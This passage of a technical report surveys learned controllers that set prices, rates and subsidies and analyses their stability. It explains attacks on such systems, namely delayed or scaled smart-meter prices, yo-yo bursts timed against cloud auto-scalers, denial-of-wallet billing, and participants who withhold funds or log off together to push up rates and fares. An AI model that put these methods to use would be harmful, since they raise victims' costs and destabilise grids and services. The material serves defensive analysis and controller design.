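# Limiting learned controllers that set prices, subsidies and other economic parameters

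## What learned economic controllers do and where they are used

A learned economic controller is a program that uses a model fitted to data to set a price, subsidy, interest rate or similar number. The number changes what people pay, receive or may use, so they respond to it, and their responses become the data for the next setting. Programs that set such numbers predate machine learning, and many still follow formulas written by hand. Crypto lending is a convenient place to study both learned and hand-written controllers, because a public program sets the interest rate and anyone can look up the history of rates, deposits and loans.

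### One lending pool

Suppose depositors have put 100 million dollars' worth of a token into a pool, and borrowers have taken out loans of 90 million against collateral worth more than the loans. Utilisation, the share of deposits that borrowers currently hold, is then 90%. Only 10 million remains for depositors who want their money back, which is thin. Very low utilisation is bad in a duller way: the interest from a few borrowers has to stretch over a lot of idle deposits. Say the operators aim for 80%. Their controller has one lever, the borrowing rate, which now stands at 5% a year, and it follows one rule:

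new rate = old rate + 0.1 × (utilisation − 80%)

Utilisation is ten points too high, so the controller raises the rate to 6%. We assume that each extra point on the rate leads borrowers to repay 6 million, and that each extra point depositors earn (the borrowing rate times utilisation, since idle money earns nothing) attracts 4 million in deposits. Loans settle at 84 million, deposits at about 101.8 million, and utilisation at 82.5%. The controller then adds a quarter of a point, followed by smaller increases, and the rate approaches roughly 6.4%, where utilisation reaches 80%.

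Here, the controller's observation is utilisation, its action is the change in the rate, and its objective is to keep utilisation near 80%. The feedback loop is the cycle in which the rate affects behaviour, which in turn affects the rate. The gain, 0.1, determines how far the controller moves the rate for a given error. The 6 and 4 million are elasticities, used here to mean the slopes of the demand and supply curves. Even in this toy case, anyone with enough money can shift utilisation and therefore the rate, and the controller's earlier rates have shaped all the data it will ever have.

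Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone having to write its rule. A program observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. For the pool, the reward might be minus the squared distance of utilisation from 80%. Future rewards matter because a rate that looks fine today can drive depositors away next month. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that simpler methods suffice when today's action does not affect tomorrow's state. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of experience, which can come from the live market, a simulator or a log of past decisions, and how far the result can be trusted depends heavily on which source is used.

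### From fixed settings to trained policies

The simplest controller is a fixed setting, which stays the same until people choose a new one. One example is the US income-tax schedule of 2018, which had seven rates from 10% to 37%. The constants used to calculate interest rates on Aave, a large crypto lending protocol, are also fixed settings, chosen by user vote. In *From Rules to Rewards*, Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025) argue that such votes were too slow in the market crises of 2022 and 2023.

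Aave itself sets its borrowing rate with a rule-based controller, a formula based on utilisation. The rate rises slowly with utilisation up to a chosen point, called the kink, and steeply beyond it. For illustration, with a base rate of zero, a kink at 80%, and slopes of 5% below the kink and 100% above it, the borrowing rate is 4% at 80% utilisation and 14% at 90%. Depositors receive the borrowing rate times utilisation, minus a share for the protocol's reserves. Qu and colleagues also describe a rule from Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm, that works in steps like the toy rule above but adds a second term for market volatility.

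A third design estimates how participants respond and then computes the setting. The controller in *AgileRate* (2024) assumes that borrowing falls linearly as the rate rises, and that deposits rise linearly with the lender's effective return. It estimates both lines by recursive least squares, a regression that updates with each new observation, and a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of older data. In the toy pool, correct estimates would give loans of 120 − 6r million and deposits of 82 + 3.2r million at a rate of r% and 80% utilisation. Loans equal 80% of deposits when r ≈ 6.4, so the controller can set that rate in one move. In *Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024), a least-squares controller found a new equilibrium rate faster than a kinked curve. Because a slope can't be estimated from a rate that never changes, AgileRate's controller randomises the rate while its estimates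 are poor and randomises less as they improve.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning do not have to assume linear demand. A neural network maps the state to a setting and need not contain a demand curve at all, but this flexibility can reduce performance. Rawat simulated a market in which a single seller chooses output each period, and measured how much less reward different learners earned over 500 periods than a seller who knew the true parameters. Recursive least squares lost about 5 units. Tabular Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, lost 800 to 1,000. The comparison favored least squares by design, since that learner started with the right functional form and known costs. The result still suggests caution about using a neural network when the shape of demand is roughly known. In this report, learned controllers include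 both estimating controllers and trained policies, but not fixed settings or rule-based formulas.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to train a policy-setter in a simulator, and later work on learned incentives adopted its simulation and the problem it studied. Four simulated workers move around a small grid world, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Work takes effort, and the most skilled worker earns about twice as much per house as the least skilled. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. A planner sets the marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers at the end. The planner can see incomes, holdings and market activity, but not workers' skill or how much they mind working.

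Workers and planner both learn by reinforcement. Each worker is rewarded for gains in its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with effort. The planner is rewarded for increases in the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a normalised Gini index, so 1 means everyone holds the same amount and 0 means one worker holds everything. Training these two levels together is hard because a new tax changes which work pays, and the workers' response then changes what the tax achieves. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes. They then introduced taxes, raising the cap on rates from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million training samples, and rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its choices.

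The comparison ran across the whole range of controllers. One baseline had no taxes and one used the US schedule. The toughest used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which belongs with the estimate-then-compute designs:

marginal rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the average weight that society puts on people earning more than z, α describes the shape of the income distribution around z, and e is the elasticity of income with respect to the share of it that people keep. The team estimated e by regression on the 30,000 most recent pairs of incomes and tax rates. Workers relearned their behavior under each tax system. The trained planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Under both the Saez and the trained schedules, workers learned to lower their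 average tax by alternating between high-income and low-income periods, but the trained planner still scored higher.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to people. Zheng and colleagues tested one schedule from the training on paid online participants, in a simplified game without trading, and scaled the income brackets down by a factor of three because people produced less. The schedule did better than the US schedule or no taxes on equality times productivity, but only about as well as Saez, so the 16% gain did not reappear. The participants faced a finished schedule rather than a planner that kept adjusting to them, which leaves the feedback loop untested on humans.

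The training method drew criticism too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, object that the planner treats the workers' learning as a black box, which adds another learner to an already unstable system, and that the gradual tax cap is a hard-to-tune patch. Their incentive designer computes how a small change in the incentive would alter what the workers learn next, and how that would affect welfare. They report clearly higher welfare in the same simulated economy, from four runs per method. However, the calculation needs a copy of each worker's learning step, which a simulator can supply but which is not available for real borrowers and taxpayers.

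### Learning from a log: the Aave study

Training a controller on a log of past decisions avoids costly live experiments and simulated people who may not behave like real ones. Qu and colleagues used daily records from March 2021 to February 2025 of Aave pools for tokens that track bitcoin and ether. The controller's inputs are liquidity, debt, rates and recent volatility, and its outputs are changes to the borrowing and deposit rates. The reward rises with the deposit rate and falls with the borrowing rate, the size of rate changes and the squared distance of utilisation from its target.

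They trained three methods:

- Behaviour cloning copies what Aave did in each recorded state.
- Conservative Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action and marks down actions that the log does not contain.
- TD3-BC also estimates long-run value, but adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

Qu and colleagues prefer TD3-BC to behavior cloning, which cannot improve on the past decisions it imitates, and to conservative Q-learning, which trained unstably. They base this preference largely on training curves, which show how smoothly the learning went but little about how a pool would fare.

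Qu and colleagues then compared the TD3-BC rates with Aave's actual rates. Over the whole period, the learned rates were slightly more volatile, with the standard deviation of rate changes rising by between 0.45% and 1.57%. (The study reports identical figures for the borrowing rates of both pools on Aave's third version, which looks like a copying error.) In stressed periods, the increase reached as much as 84%. The learned policy raised borrowing rates sooner when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and paid depositors more during the ether crash of August 2024. The researchers interpret this as resilience, better protection against bad debt and better retention of depositors.

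The evidence does not support a claim that strong, partly because the training data included the crises. The larger problem is that the log holds only one reaction per day, the reaction to the rate Aave charged. If Aave charged 6% on some day and the learned policy would have charged 9%, the next row still shows what borrowers did at 6%, so the data cannot show whether 9% would have stabilised the pool or emptied it. Statistical methods can recover little of this missing information, because Aave sets its rate by a fixed curve based on utilisation. Between votes to change the curve, the log never shows two different rates at the same utilisation. The higher deposit rate is also partly an artefact of the study's design. On Aave, borrowers' interest funds the deposit rate, but the study's policy sets the two rates separately and is rewarded directly for raising the deposit rate.

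Rawat showed in an experiment that such logs can mislead badly. He simulated a shop whose customers get used to discounts, and used logged data to rank six pricing policies whose true values he knew. When the log came from a single incumbent policy, the main estimator's ranking had a correlation of −0.33 with the truth, so it tended to rank worse policies higher. Fully randomised discounts gave −0.04, because they never produced customers used to paying full price, whom the best policy would face. A log that mixed seven past policies gave 0.70. Aave's history resembles the log from the single incumbent, but without the random exploration that Rawat's incumbent did some of the time.

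### What runs live

Live lending protocols use the rule-based curve, though automated risk agents now also adjust some of Aave's parameters. The estimating controllers are research proposals, and the trained policies have been tested only on historical data. Reinforcement learning has been deployed outside lending, but Rawat calls such deployments rare and seldom well documented, and most of them do not set prices.

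Two of the systems in his survey did set prices. From July 2018 Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, let trained policies price thousands of products. It had first trained them on the decisions of its human pricing specialists, because a policy that started from nothing would have lost money while it learned. In one trial the policy marked down 500 luxury items and stayed profitable, while staff pricing similar goods by hand began to make losses. In 2015 a Chinese budget hotel chain tried a learned system at five hotels. The system chose only the average discount, from 10%, 20% or 30%, and a conventional optimiser divided the rooms among sales channels. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8%, and the chain adopted the system. Both cases are old, and neither shows what the two companies use in 2026.

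The evidence from ride-hailing is mixed. DiDi, the Chinese platform, deployed a learner that estimates how much a driver's future location is worth, and an ordinary matching algorithm uses those estimates to assign trips. In a two-week test across five cities, drivers' income rose by 1.3%. The system affects how much each driver earns but does not set fares. For subsidies, the method in *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure* (2025) kept spending within 0.3 percentage points of budget in two scenarios with competing prices, but this was in the paper's own simulator. Extra pay for drivers in busy areas is certainly in use. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026) cites pages from May 2026 on Uber's surge zones and Lyft's bonus zones, though a zone on a map could come from either a formula or a trained policy.

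In advertising, Meta kept its existing bidding formula and used reinforcement learning offline to tune the formula's couple of dozen constants, so the live system still runs a formula. To get usable data, the company first added random noise to live bids for two weeks, which reduced performance by about half a percent. The Aave log lacks this kind of variation. The tuned constants then gained about 0.17% in tests over about 50 billion ad impressions each.

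The most recent large deployment in Rawat's survey is Alibaba's stock-ordering system, which covered more than 100,000 Tmall products in October 2025. It decides how much to order but does not set prices. Rawat's table of confirmed deployments spans nine domains, from video recommendation to chip design, but has no row for electricity tariffs or cloud-computing prices. The closest entry is a controller that adjusted cooling equipment, rather than electricity prices, and cut the energy use of chiller plants at two sites by 9% and 13%.

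## Checking whether the feedback loop is stable

A controller that moves a price in the right direction can still make matters worse if it moves the price too far or acts on old data. A few lines of algebra can reveal this problem in a simple controller before launch. More complicated controllers, including trained policies, usually behave like simple ones when the price is close to its resting point, so the same algebra gives a first check on them.

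### Gain, response slope and delay

Suppose a controller resets a price p once per step to hold demand at a target D*. It follows the rule

p(t+1) = p(t) + k × (D(p(t)) − D*)

where k is the gain. Suppose also that demand falls along a straight line, D = a − bp. The response slope b is the demand lost for each unit added to the price. At some price p*, demand is exactly on target. If e is the error, p − p*, then demand misses its target by −b × e, and the rule becomes

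e(t+1) = (1 − kb) × e(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so kb must lie between 0 and 2. At kb = 1, the price reaches p* in one step. Between 0 and 1, it approaches p* gradually from one side, and between 1 and 2, it overshoots p* by less each time. Whether a gain of k = 0.4 is safe therefore depends on b.

Now suppose the demand data arrive one step late. The controller corrects the previous error instead of the current one:

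e(t+1) = e(t) − kb × e(t−1)

If the error is multiplied by a constant factor z each step, then z² − z + kb = 0. The two solutions multiply to kb, so when kb exceeds 1/4 and they become complex, each has size √(kb). The error then oscillates, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √(kb) each step. The loop settles only if kb is between 0 and 1, half the earlier range.

Here is the error for b = 4, starting from a price that has stood one unit too high for two steps:

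| Step | k = 0.4, fresh data | k = 0.4, data one step late | k = 0.6, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −2.20 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.24 | −2.74 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2.28 | 3.84 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 4.26 | −5.38 |

With k = 0.4, kb is 1.6, so the loop settles on fresh data (the factor is −0.6) but diverges when the data are one step late. With k = 0.6, kb is 2.4 and the loop diverges even on fresh data.

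Longer delays shrink the range further. The upper limit on kb is about 0.62 for two steps of delay, 0.45 for three and 0.35 for four. Running a sluggish controller more often can therefore make the loop unstable. If data always arrive an hour late, moving from hourly to quarter-hourly updates turns one step of delay into four.

The toy lending pool from the previous section had a gain of 0.1, and near its target each one-point increase in the rate lowered utilisation by about 7 points, so its kb is about 0.7. The pool settles smoothly when the data is fresh, settles with fading swings when the data is one step old, and never settles when the data is two steps old.

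### Delaying or scaling the price signal

An attacker can destabilise the controller without breaking into it by changing what participants see, or when they see it, because that changes the slope or the delay. Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, analysed such attacks for electricity tariffs that change every half-hour or hour, where smart meters receive each new price.

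The obvious way to set such a price is to pick the one at which suppliers would produce what consumers used last period. In the team's simulation this made the price bounce between its minimum and maximum. They replaced it with a rule that moves the old price in proportion to the gap between supply and demand:

new price = old price − 2η / (s + d) × (supply − demand)

Here s is how fast supply rises with the price, d is how fast demand falls as the price rises, and η is a number the operator chooses. The gap responds to the price with slope s + d, so kb is 2η, and the loop is stable for η between 0 and 1. People write the formula by hand, but the operator has to estimate d from past prices and demand, which makes this an estimating controller. Most of the analysis assumes the estimate of d is right.

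In the delay attack, some consumers act on old prices, for instance because an attacker has set back the clocks in their meters. If every consumer is one period late, the loop is guaranteed to be stable only when η is below 0.5, which is again the condition kb < 1. If at most half of the consumers are late, the attack cannot destabilise the loop, no matter how long the delay is.

The straight-line model shows why. When a fraction ρ of consumers acts on the price from τ steps ago, the new error is

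e(t+1) = (1 − kb(1 − ρ)) × e(t) − kbρ × e(t−τ)

When ρ is below a half and kb is between 0 and 2, the sizes of the two weights add up to less than 1, so the new error is always smaller than the larger of the two old ones. An attacker may be able to reach half of all meters more easily than it sounds, because many may take their time from the same servers. Tan and colleagues single out those servers as the thing to protect.

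The scaling attack multiplies the price that consumers see by a constant. Tan and colleagues mostly use a demand curve with constant elasticity, on which a 1% price change always shifts price-sensitive demand by the same percentage. When the displayed price is too low, consumers use more power, so the same percentage is a larger amount and the loop gain rises. In one example with η = 0.8, the loop settled when the attacker multiplied prices by 0.59 but not when the factor was 0.57. Inflating the price was harmless. Which direction is dangerous depends on the shape of the demand curve, although the abstract presents the result as general. With straight-line demand, showing consumers double the true price doubles b, so inflating the price is dangerous instead.

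The team then simulated a local network of 1,405 houses with half-hourly prices and η = 0.5. When every house received prices nine periods late, small mismatches grew until overloads on lines and transformers reached 350%. In another run, 65% of the houses received prices 12 hours late. The system seemed to diverge, then settled down without any emergency, but diverged again from the twelfth day as ordinary demand changed, so a week-long trial could have judged it stable.

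These results are early and rest on a linear approximation, and the simulation assumes that the attacker can already alter the meters' prices. Real attackers are not limited to a constant delay or a constant multiple. *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano) extends the analysis to attackers who can send any false prices they choose.

### Pulsing demand in time with the controller

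Someone with no access to the price signal can still create real demand, and can time it to have a larger effect on the price. Take b = 4, k = 0.4 and fresh data again. An attacker who adds one unit of demand in every step raises the resting price by 0.25. If the attacker instead adds two units in every other step, the total is the same, but the price alternates between 1.25 above the old resting point and 0.75 below it. The swings are this large because the factor of −0.6 already makes the price alternate, and the pulses arrive in time with it. At k = 0.1, the same pulses would only move the price between 0.19 and 0.31 above the old resting point.

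The best-studied attack of this type targets cloud auto-scaling. An auto-scaler is a rule-based controller that rents more machines when load stays above a threshold and releases them when load falls. The customer pays for the machines it rents, and it responds with a delay because new machines take minutes to start. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) describes the yo-yo attack, which sends a burst of bogus traffic until the new machines are running, stops until the auto-scaler has released them, and then repeats. The site is slow during each burst, and afterwards the victim pays for idle machines. This challenges the common belief that auto-scaling reduces a flood of bogus traffic to a billing problem.

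Cohen Gadol (2016), in *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, gives the arithmetic for a medium-sized shopping site with ten machines. The attack triples the site's traffic. The scaler waits one minute before acting, machines take two minutes to start, and the same times apply on the way down. The averages over the attack are:

| Attack | Scaler | Attack traffic sent | Extra machines | Extra load per machine |
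|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood | Adds all machines at once | 100% | 200% | about 0% |
| Yo-yo | Adds all machines at once | 50% | 166% | 100% |
| Yo-yo | Adds one machine at a time | 50% | 100% | 30% |

The yo-yo attack uses half the traffic of a steady flood but causes most of the extra cost and also slows the site. The scaler that moves in one large step does worse than the gradual one, as we would expect from the stability condition, because its gain is higher. But the gradual scaler would need about an hour to add the 20 machines that a steady flood requires.

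Cohen Gadol also ran the attack on a small test service on Amazon's cloud, where the number of machines and the response times broadly followed the model. The attacker could tell that new machines weren't ready yet, without inside knowledge of the scaler's state, when probe requests took more than a second to answer. As a defence, Cohen Gadol recommends scaling up quickly and down slowly, which makes the site more responsive but increases the bill.

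Faster startup gives only limited protection against the attack. *Kubernetes Autoscaling* (Ben David and Bremler-Barr, 2021) tested the attack on Google's service for containers, lightweight packages of software that start in under 30 seconds. The containers still run on virtual machines, which took two minutes to start and stood idle for ten minutes before the scaler released them. Bursts lasting ten minutes in every 30 pushed the number of virtual machines from 4 to 32.

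Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the weakness has persisted since these early tests. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) covers services that bill for every function call. An attacker can run up costs on these services without slowing them, so the usual performance alarms don't go off. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, still lists the yo-yo attack. It also cites experiments on Google's cloud in which automatic detection of a flood took up to 45 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes that a full cycle of the Kubernetes attack lasted.

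### What retraining adds

The analysis so far assumes that the controller's rule is fixed. But a learned controller may also refit its model from time to time, using data that reflect the prices its old model set. Machine-learning theorists call this performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it is supposed to predict. Retraining is then a second, slower feedback loop with its own stability condition.

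Suppose a controller forecasts demand as m and sets the price at p = c + g × m, so a higher forecast raises the price. If actual demand is a − bp, it works out to a − bc − bg × m. When the operators retrain by replacing the forecast with the demand they just observed, each round multiplies the forecast's error by −bg. If b = 4 and g = 0.2, the factor is −0.8 and the forecasts settle. If g is 0.3 instead, the factor is −1.2 and the error grows each round. A forecast that is too high raises the price and lowers demand, so the next forecast is too low by a larger amount.

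Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, proved a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. Curvature is the minimum rate at which the slope of the training loss increases as the parameters move, and it must be positive. Smoothness is the maximum rate at which that slope changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error, curvature and smoothness are equal, so the theorem requires sensitivity to be below 1. In the example, sensitivity is bg, so the theorem gives the same condition as the algebra. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose training loss generally lacks the required curvature. Even where the guarantee applies, the stable model is only the best fit to the data it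 causes, and another model might lead to a better outcome.

Operators can easily stabilise the loop by moving the forecast only a fraction w of the way towards the new data, which changes the factor to 1 − w(1 + bg). For g = 0.3 and w = 0.5 the factor is −0.1, so the loop that diverged before now settles almost at once.

Retraining can also bias the estimate of b. A controller that raises the price when demand is high logs high prices alongside high demand. If busy periods last longer than one step, a plain regression on that log will understate how strongly the price reduces demand, and may even get the sign wrong. Understating the slope makes the gain too high. A controller that aims for kb = 1 sets k to 1 divided by its estimate of b, so if the estimate is less than half the true slope, the real kb exceeds 2. Tan and colleagues derive the same tolerance for their pricing rule, which stays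 stable at η = 0.5 as long as the operator understates the demand slope by less than 50%. A smaller η allows a larger error. The randomised rates in AgileRate, described in the previous section, partly protect against this problem because random price changes don't follow demand.

### A controller for token buybacks

Response slopes can also change considerably without an attacker or retraining, as a recent crypto proposal shows. *A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that pay computer owners in the network's own token to run AI models. When the token's price falls below its moving average, a treasury buys tokens and destroys them. A PID controller, a standard rule-based design, sets the size of each purchase by adding three terms: the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.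 The purchase cannot exceed a set fraction of the treasury, and the controller stops accumulating error while the treasury is empty.

Treating a token economy as a control problem is an older idea. *A Control Theoretic Approach to Infrastructure-Centric Blockchain Tokenomics* (Akcin, Streit and colleagues, 2022) used a controller that plans purchases and payments from a demand forecast. In simulation it did up to 2.4 times better than a PID controller, or 2.7 times better on real demand data from the wireless network Helium. That advantage depends on a decent forecast, which a PID controller does not need.

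Cheng and colleagues model the market as a single automated pool that holds tokens and dollars. Spending J dollars in a pool that holds y dollars raises the logarithm of the price by about 2J/y. A $100,000 purchase lifts the price by about 2% in a pool with $10 million, and by 21% in a pool with $1 million. The response slope grows as the pool shrinks, so a gain tuned in a deep pool can be far too high in a shallow one. Cheng and colleagues call this the "Whale in a Puddle" risk.

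The cap on spending reduces the gain when liquidity dries up only if the treasury shrinks along with the pool. If the treasury is full and the pool is shallow, the gain is high. The paper argues that the cap reduces the gain automatically, but its limitations section acknowledges that the controller cannot adapt its gain to the market.

Another gap in the stability analysis is that its published equation has each purchase respond to the price it produces, while in the paper's market model the price moves only after the purchase. With only the proportional term of the PID controller, stability puts no upper limit on the gain in the published equation, whereas the market model gives the usual limit of 2. The analysis also holds the target price constant, but the real target is a moving average that follows the price.

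In the simulated high-volatility market, the controller reduced price volatility by 66% compared with no buybacks and by 46% compared with a simple threshold rule, which is the more useful comparison. Volatility was 0.45 under a policy trained by reinforcement learning, 0.30 under the PID controller and 0.26 under a forecasting controller labelled an oracle. On these figures, the hand-written PID controller beat the learned policy, but the team built the simulator and tuned the PID controller for it.

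The results were considerably different under attack. Cheng and colleagues simulated an adversary who drains the treasury by manipulating prices over many steps, and who can also profit from this through trading. At the largest attack budget, the threshold rule lost 72.3% of the treasury and the standard PID controller lost 48.2%. A version of the PID controller that limits the accumulated error and its reaction to sudden price changes lost 8.5%.

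These results all come from simulation. The simulated token trades in one pool, while a real token may trade on several exchanges at once. The paper describes a front-running attack, in which a trader buys just before a buyback and sells just after it, but reports no results for one. Its proof that the treasury never runs out omits the fixed operating costs that the paper includes in another equation, and with those costs and no revenue, the treasury does reach zero.

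### What to measure before launch

The response slope b should be estimated from randomised price changes rather than from the controller's ordinary log. Each change needs to last at least one full control step, because b is the response within a step. It helps to repeat the changes at quiet and busy times and use the steepest plausible slope rather than the average.

The delay is the time between a price change and its effect reaching the controller. It includes the time participants take to see the new price and act on it, and the time their actions take to pass through meters, reports or data feeds. The calculation should use the longest delay that occurs in normal operation, counted in control steps.

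For a hand-written rule, the gain k is in the formula. For a trained policy, testers can measure it by changing the observed demand slightly, with everything else held fixed, and recording how far the setting moves. They should repeat this across the whole operating range, especially at its edges, where both the gain and the response slope can jump. On the illustrative lending curve in the previous section, one extra point of utilisation raises the rate by 0.05 points below the kink and by a full point above it, so the gain increases twentyfold just as the pool is running short of cash. Thin liquidity can multiply the response slope at the same time, as in the token pool.

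Suppose b is between 3 and 5 in the tests, and the data arrive up to two steps late. The limit on kb is then about 0.62, so at the steepest slope, b = 5, k has to stay below 0.12. Setting k to 0.06 makes the controller slower, but the loop would remain stable even if an attacker or a faulty data feed increased the delay to four steps.

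## How participants can move the parameter for profit

Participants can manipulate a controller without giving it false data (the next section covers false data). Their deposits, loans and purchases are the controller's input, so anyone who trades on a large enough scale can choose trades for their effect on the parameter. This has a cost, because the participant trades differently from how it otherwise would, so manipulation is profitable only if a better price on the remaining trades more than covers that cost.

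### Holding back deposits

Suppose a pool has 100 million in deposits, 80 million in loans and the illustrative fixed curve from the first section. The borrowing rate on this curve is 4% at 80% utilisation and rises one percentage point for each further point of utilisation. If the protocol keeps none of the interest, depositors earn 4% × 80% = 3.2%, so a lender with 10 million in the pool earns 320,000 a year. If this lender withdraws half of its money and nobody else reacts, utilisation rises to 84.2%, the borrowing rate to 8.2% and the deposit rate to 6.9%. The lender then earns about 346,000 a year on the remaining 5 million and can invest the other 5 million elsewhere.

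This tactic is called strategic withholding, and *AgileRate* credits Aviv Yaish and colleagues with first describing it, in 2023. A large borrower can use it in the other direction by taking part of a loan elsewhere, even at a slightly worse rate, to lower the pool's rate on the rest.

The profit depends on other participants not responding to the rate change. If other borrowers repay 6 million for each extra point on the rate, as in the toy pool, the same withdrawal raises the borrowing rate only to about 4.6%. The remaining 5 million then earns about 184,000, so the withdrawn half must earn 2.7% elsewhere for the lender to break even. A lender who could earn much more than 3.2% elsewhere would not have been in the pool, so the lender has little to gain from withdrawing.

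### Drivers who log off together

A participant must be large to profit from withholding, but many small participants can achieve the same effect by acting together. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report from May 2019, describes the best-known case. Between 120 and 150 drivers sometimes waited in a parking lot outside the Washington airport. Several times a night, they switched off their apps for a minute or two, so that the companies' software registered no available drivers and raised the fare. They then switched the apps back on and took the higher fare.

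One driver said on camera that the group switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19. According to Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, Lyft responded that it would deactivate drivers who tampered with surge pricing. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that it had systems to prevent it, but Complex (2019) noted that WJLA then reported the same practice in other cities.

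This is decent evidence that drivers coordinated and believed it worked, but much weaker evidence of how far they moved the fare. The dollar amounts come from an anonymous driver, and the reports include no fare records from either company. Drivers also logged off just before a planeload of passengers arrived, when fares might have gone up anyway. Separating the two effects would require fares from similar flights with and without a log-off. It is unclear from the reports whether a learned or a rule-based controller set the surge.

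### Training a seller to charge less

If a lender withdraws money to raise the interest rate, a fixed curve returns to the old rate as soon as the lender puts the money back. A learned controller keeps the data from the withdrawal, so withholding money for a short time can get the lender better rates for a long time.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses how buyers can manipulate a learned price in online advertising. An advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day from the same seller and is often the only bidder. The seller is then effectively posting a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects, and learning from the responses. Many learning algorithms have a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that the average revenue shortfall against the best fixed price in hindsight goes to zero. If a buyer who values each slot at $1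 rejects every price above 5 cents, then 5 cents is the best fixed price in hindsight. The guarantee still holds even though the seller loses 95% of the possible revenue, and a better learning algorithm would only reach 5 cents sooner.

Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the gap between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, one who accepts any price below the slot's value. They assume that the buyer knows the algorithm and plays the best response to it. What protects the seller is the buyer's impatience. If a purchase in round t is worth γ^(t−1) times as much to the buyer as one in the first round, the buyer's horizon is

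T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

over T rounds. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is about 100 rounds, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 1,000. A buyer with no discounting has a horizon of T.

Their simplest algorithm, Monotone, starts at the highest possible price, multiplies it by β (slightly below 1) after each rejection, and leaves it alone after an acceptance. When the game is long compared with the buyer's horizon, the best response for a buyer with a fixed value v is to hold out until the price falls to about

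v / (1 + (1 − β) × T_γ)

and to accept from then on. Suppose there are a million rounds, v is 0.50, and β is 1000/1001, the value that Amin and colleagues recommend for a game of that length:

| Buyer | Rejections before the first purchase | Price from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | about 690 | 0.50 |
| Horizon of 100 rounds | about 790 | 0.45 |
| Horizon of 1,000 rounds | about 1,390 | 0.25 |
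| Horizon of 10,000 rounds | about 3,090 | 0.05 |

Cutting the price more slowly helps considerably. With β = 0.9999, the buyer with a horizon of 1,000 rounds holds out for about 7,900 rounds, less than 1% of the game, and then pays 0.45 instead of 0.25. The seller's revenue rises from about 250,000 to 450,000. An attacker gives up more to manipulate a slow controller because it has to go without buying for longer.

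The second algorithm, Phased, tests each price on a list a set number of times, charges the best one for the rest of the phase, and then starts a new phase twice as long. The buyer has no reason to lie during the charging rounds, because those answers do not affect later prices. A buyer who lies during the testing rounds misses worthwhile purchases, so testing discourages lying as well as measuring demand.

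Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12. If buyers are fully patient, meaning they don't discount the future, the seller can lose at least 1/12 per round on average, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, however many rounds there are. A seller who posted random prices and never acted on the buyer's answers would get honest answers and learn demand accurately. But using those answers to set prices gives a patient buyer a reason to answer dishonestly.

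The model has one buyer and a seller who maximises revenue, while a lending pool has many participants and a utilisation target. The difficulty disappears if each buyer comes only once, because no buyer's answers affect their own later price. A pool cannot fully reproduce this, because it charges all borrowers the same rate and the large ones stay. Later research covers the buyer's side in more detail. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives practical strategies for bidders facing a seller who tests and then charges. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys the field, including ways for buyers to lower a reserve price.

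### How AgileRate learns

AgileRate's designers measured both how well their controller tracks the market and how far a large participant can move it. The controller's two estimated lines put loans at b − ar and deposits at cru − d, where r is the borrowing rate and u is utilisation. For a target utilisation U*, it aims for the rate

r = (b + dU*) / (a + cU*²)

The least-squares estimates minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

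sum over past steps τ of ρ^(t−τ) × (observed − predicted)²

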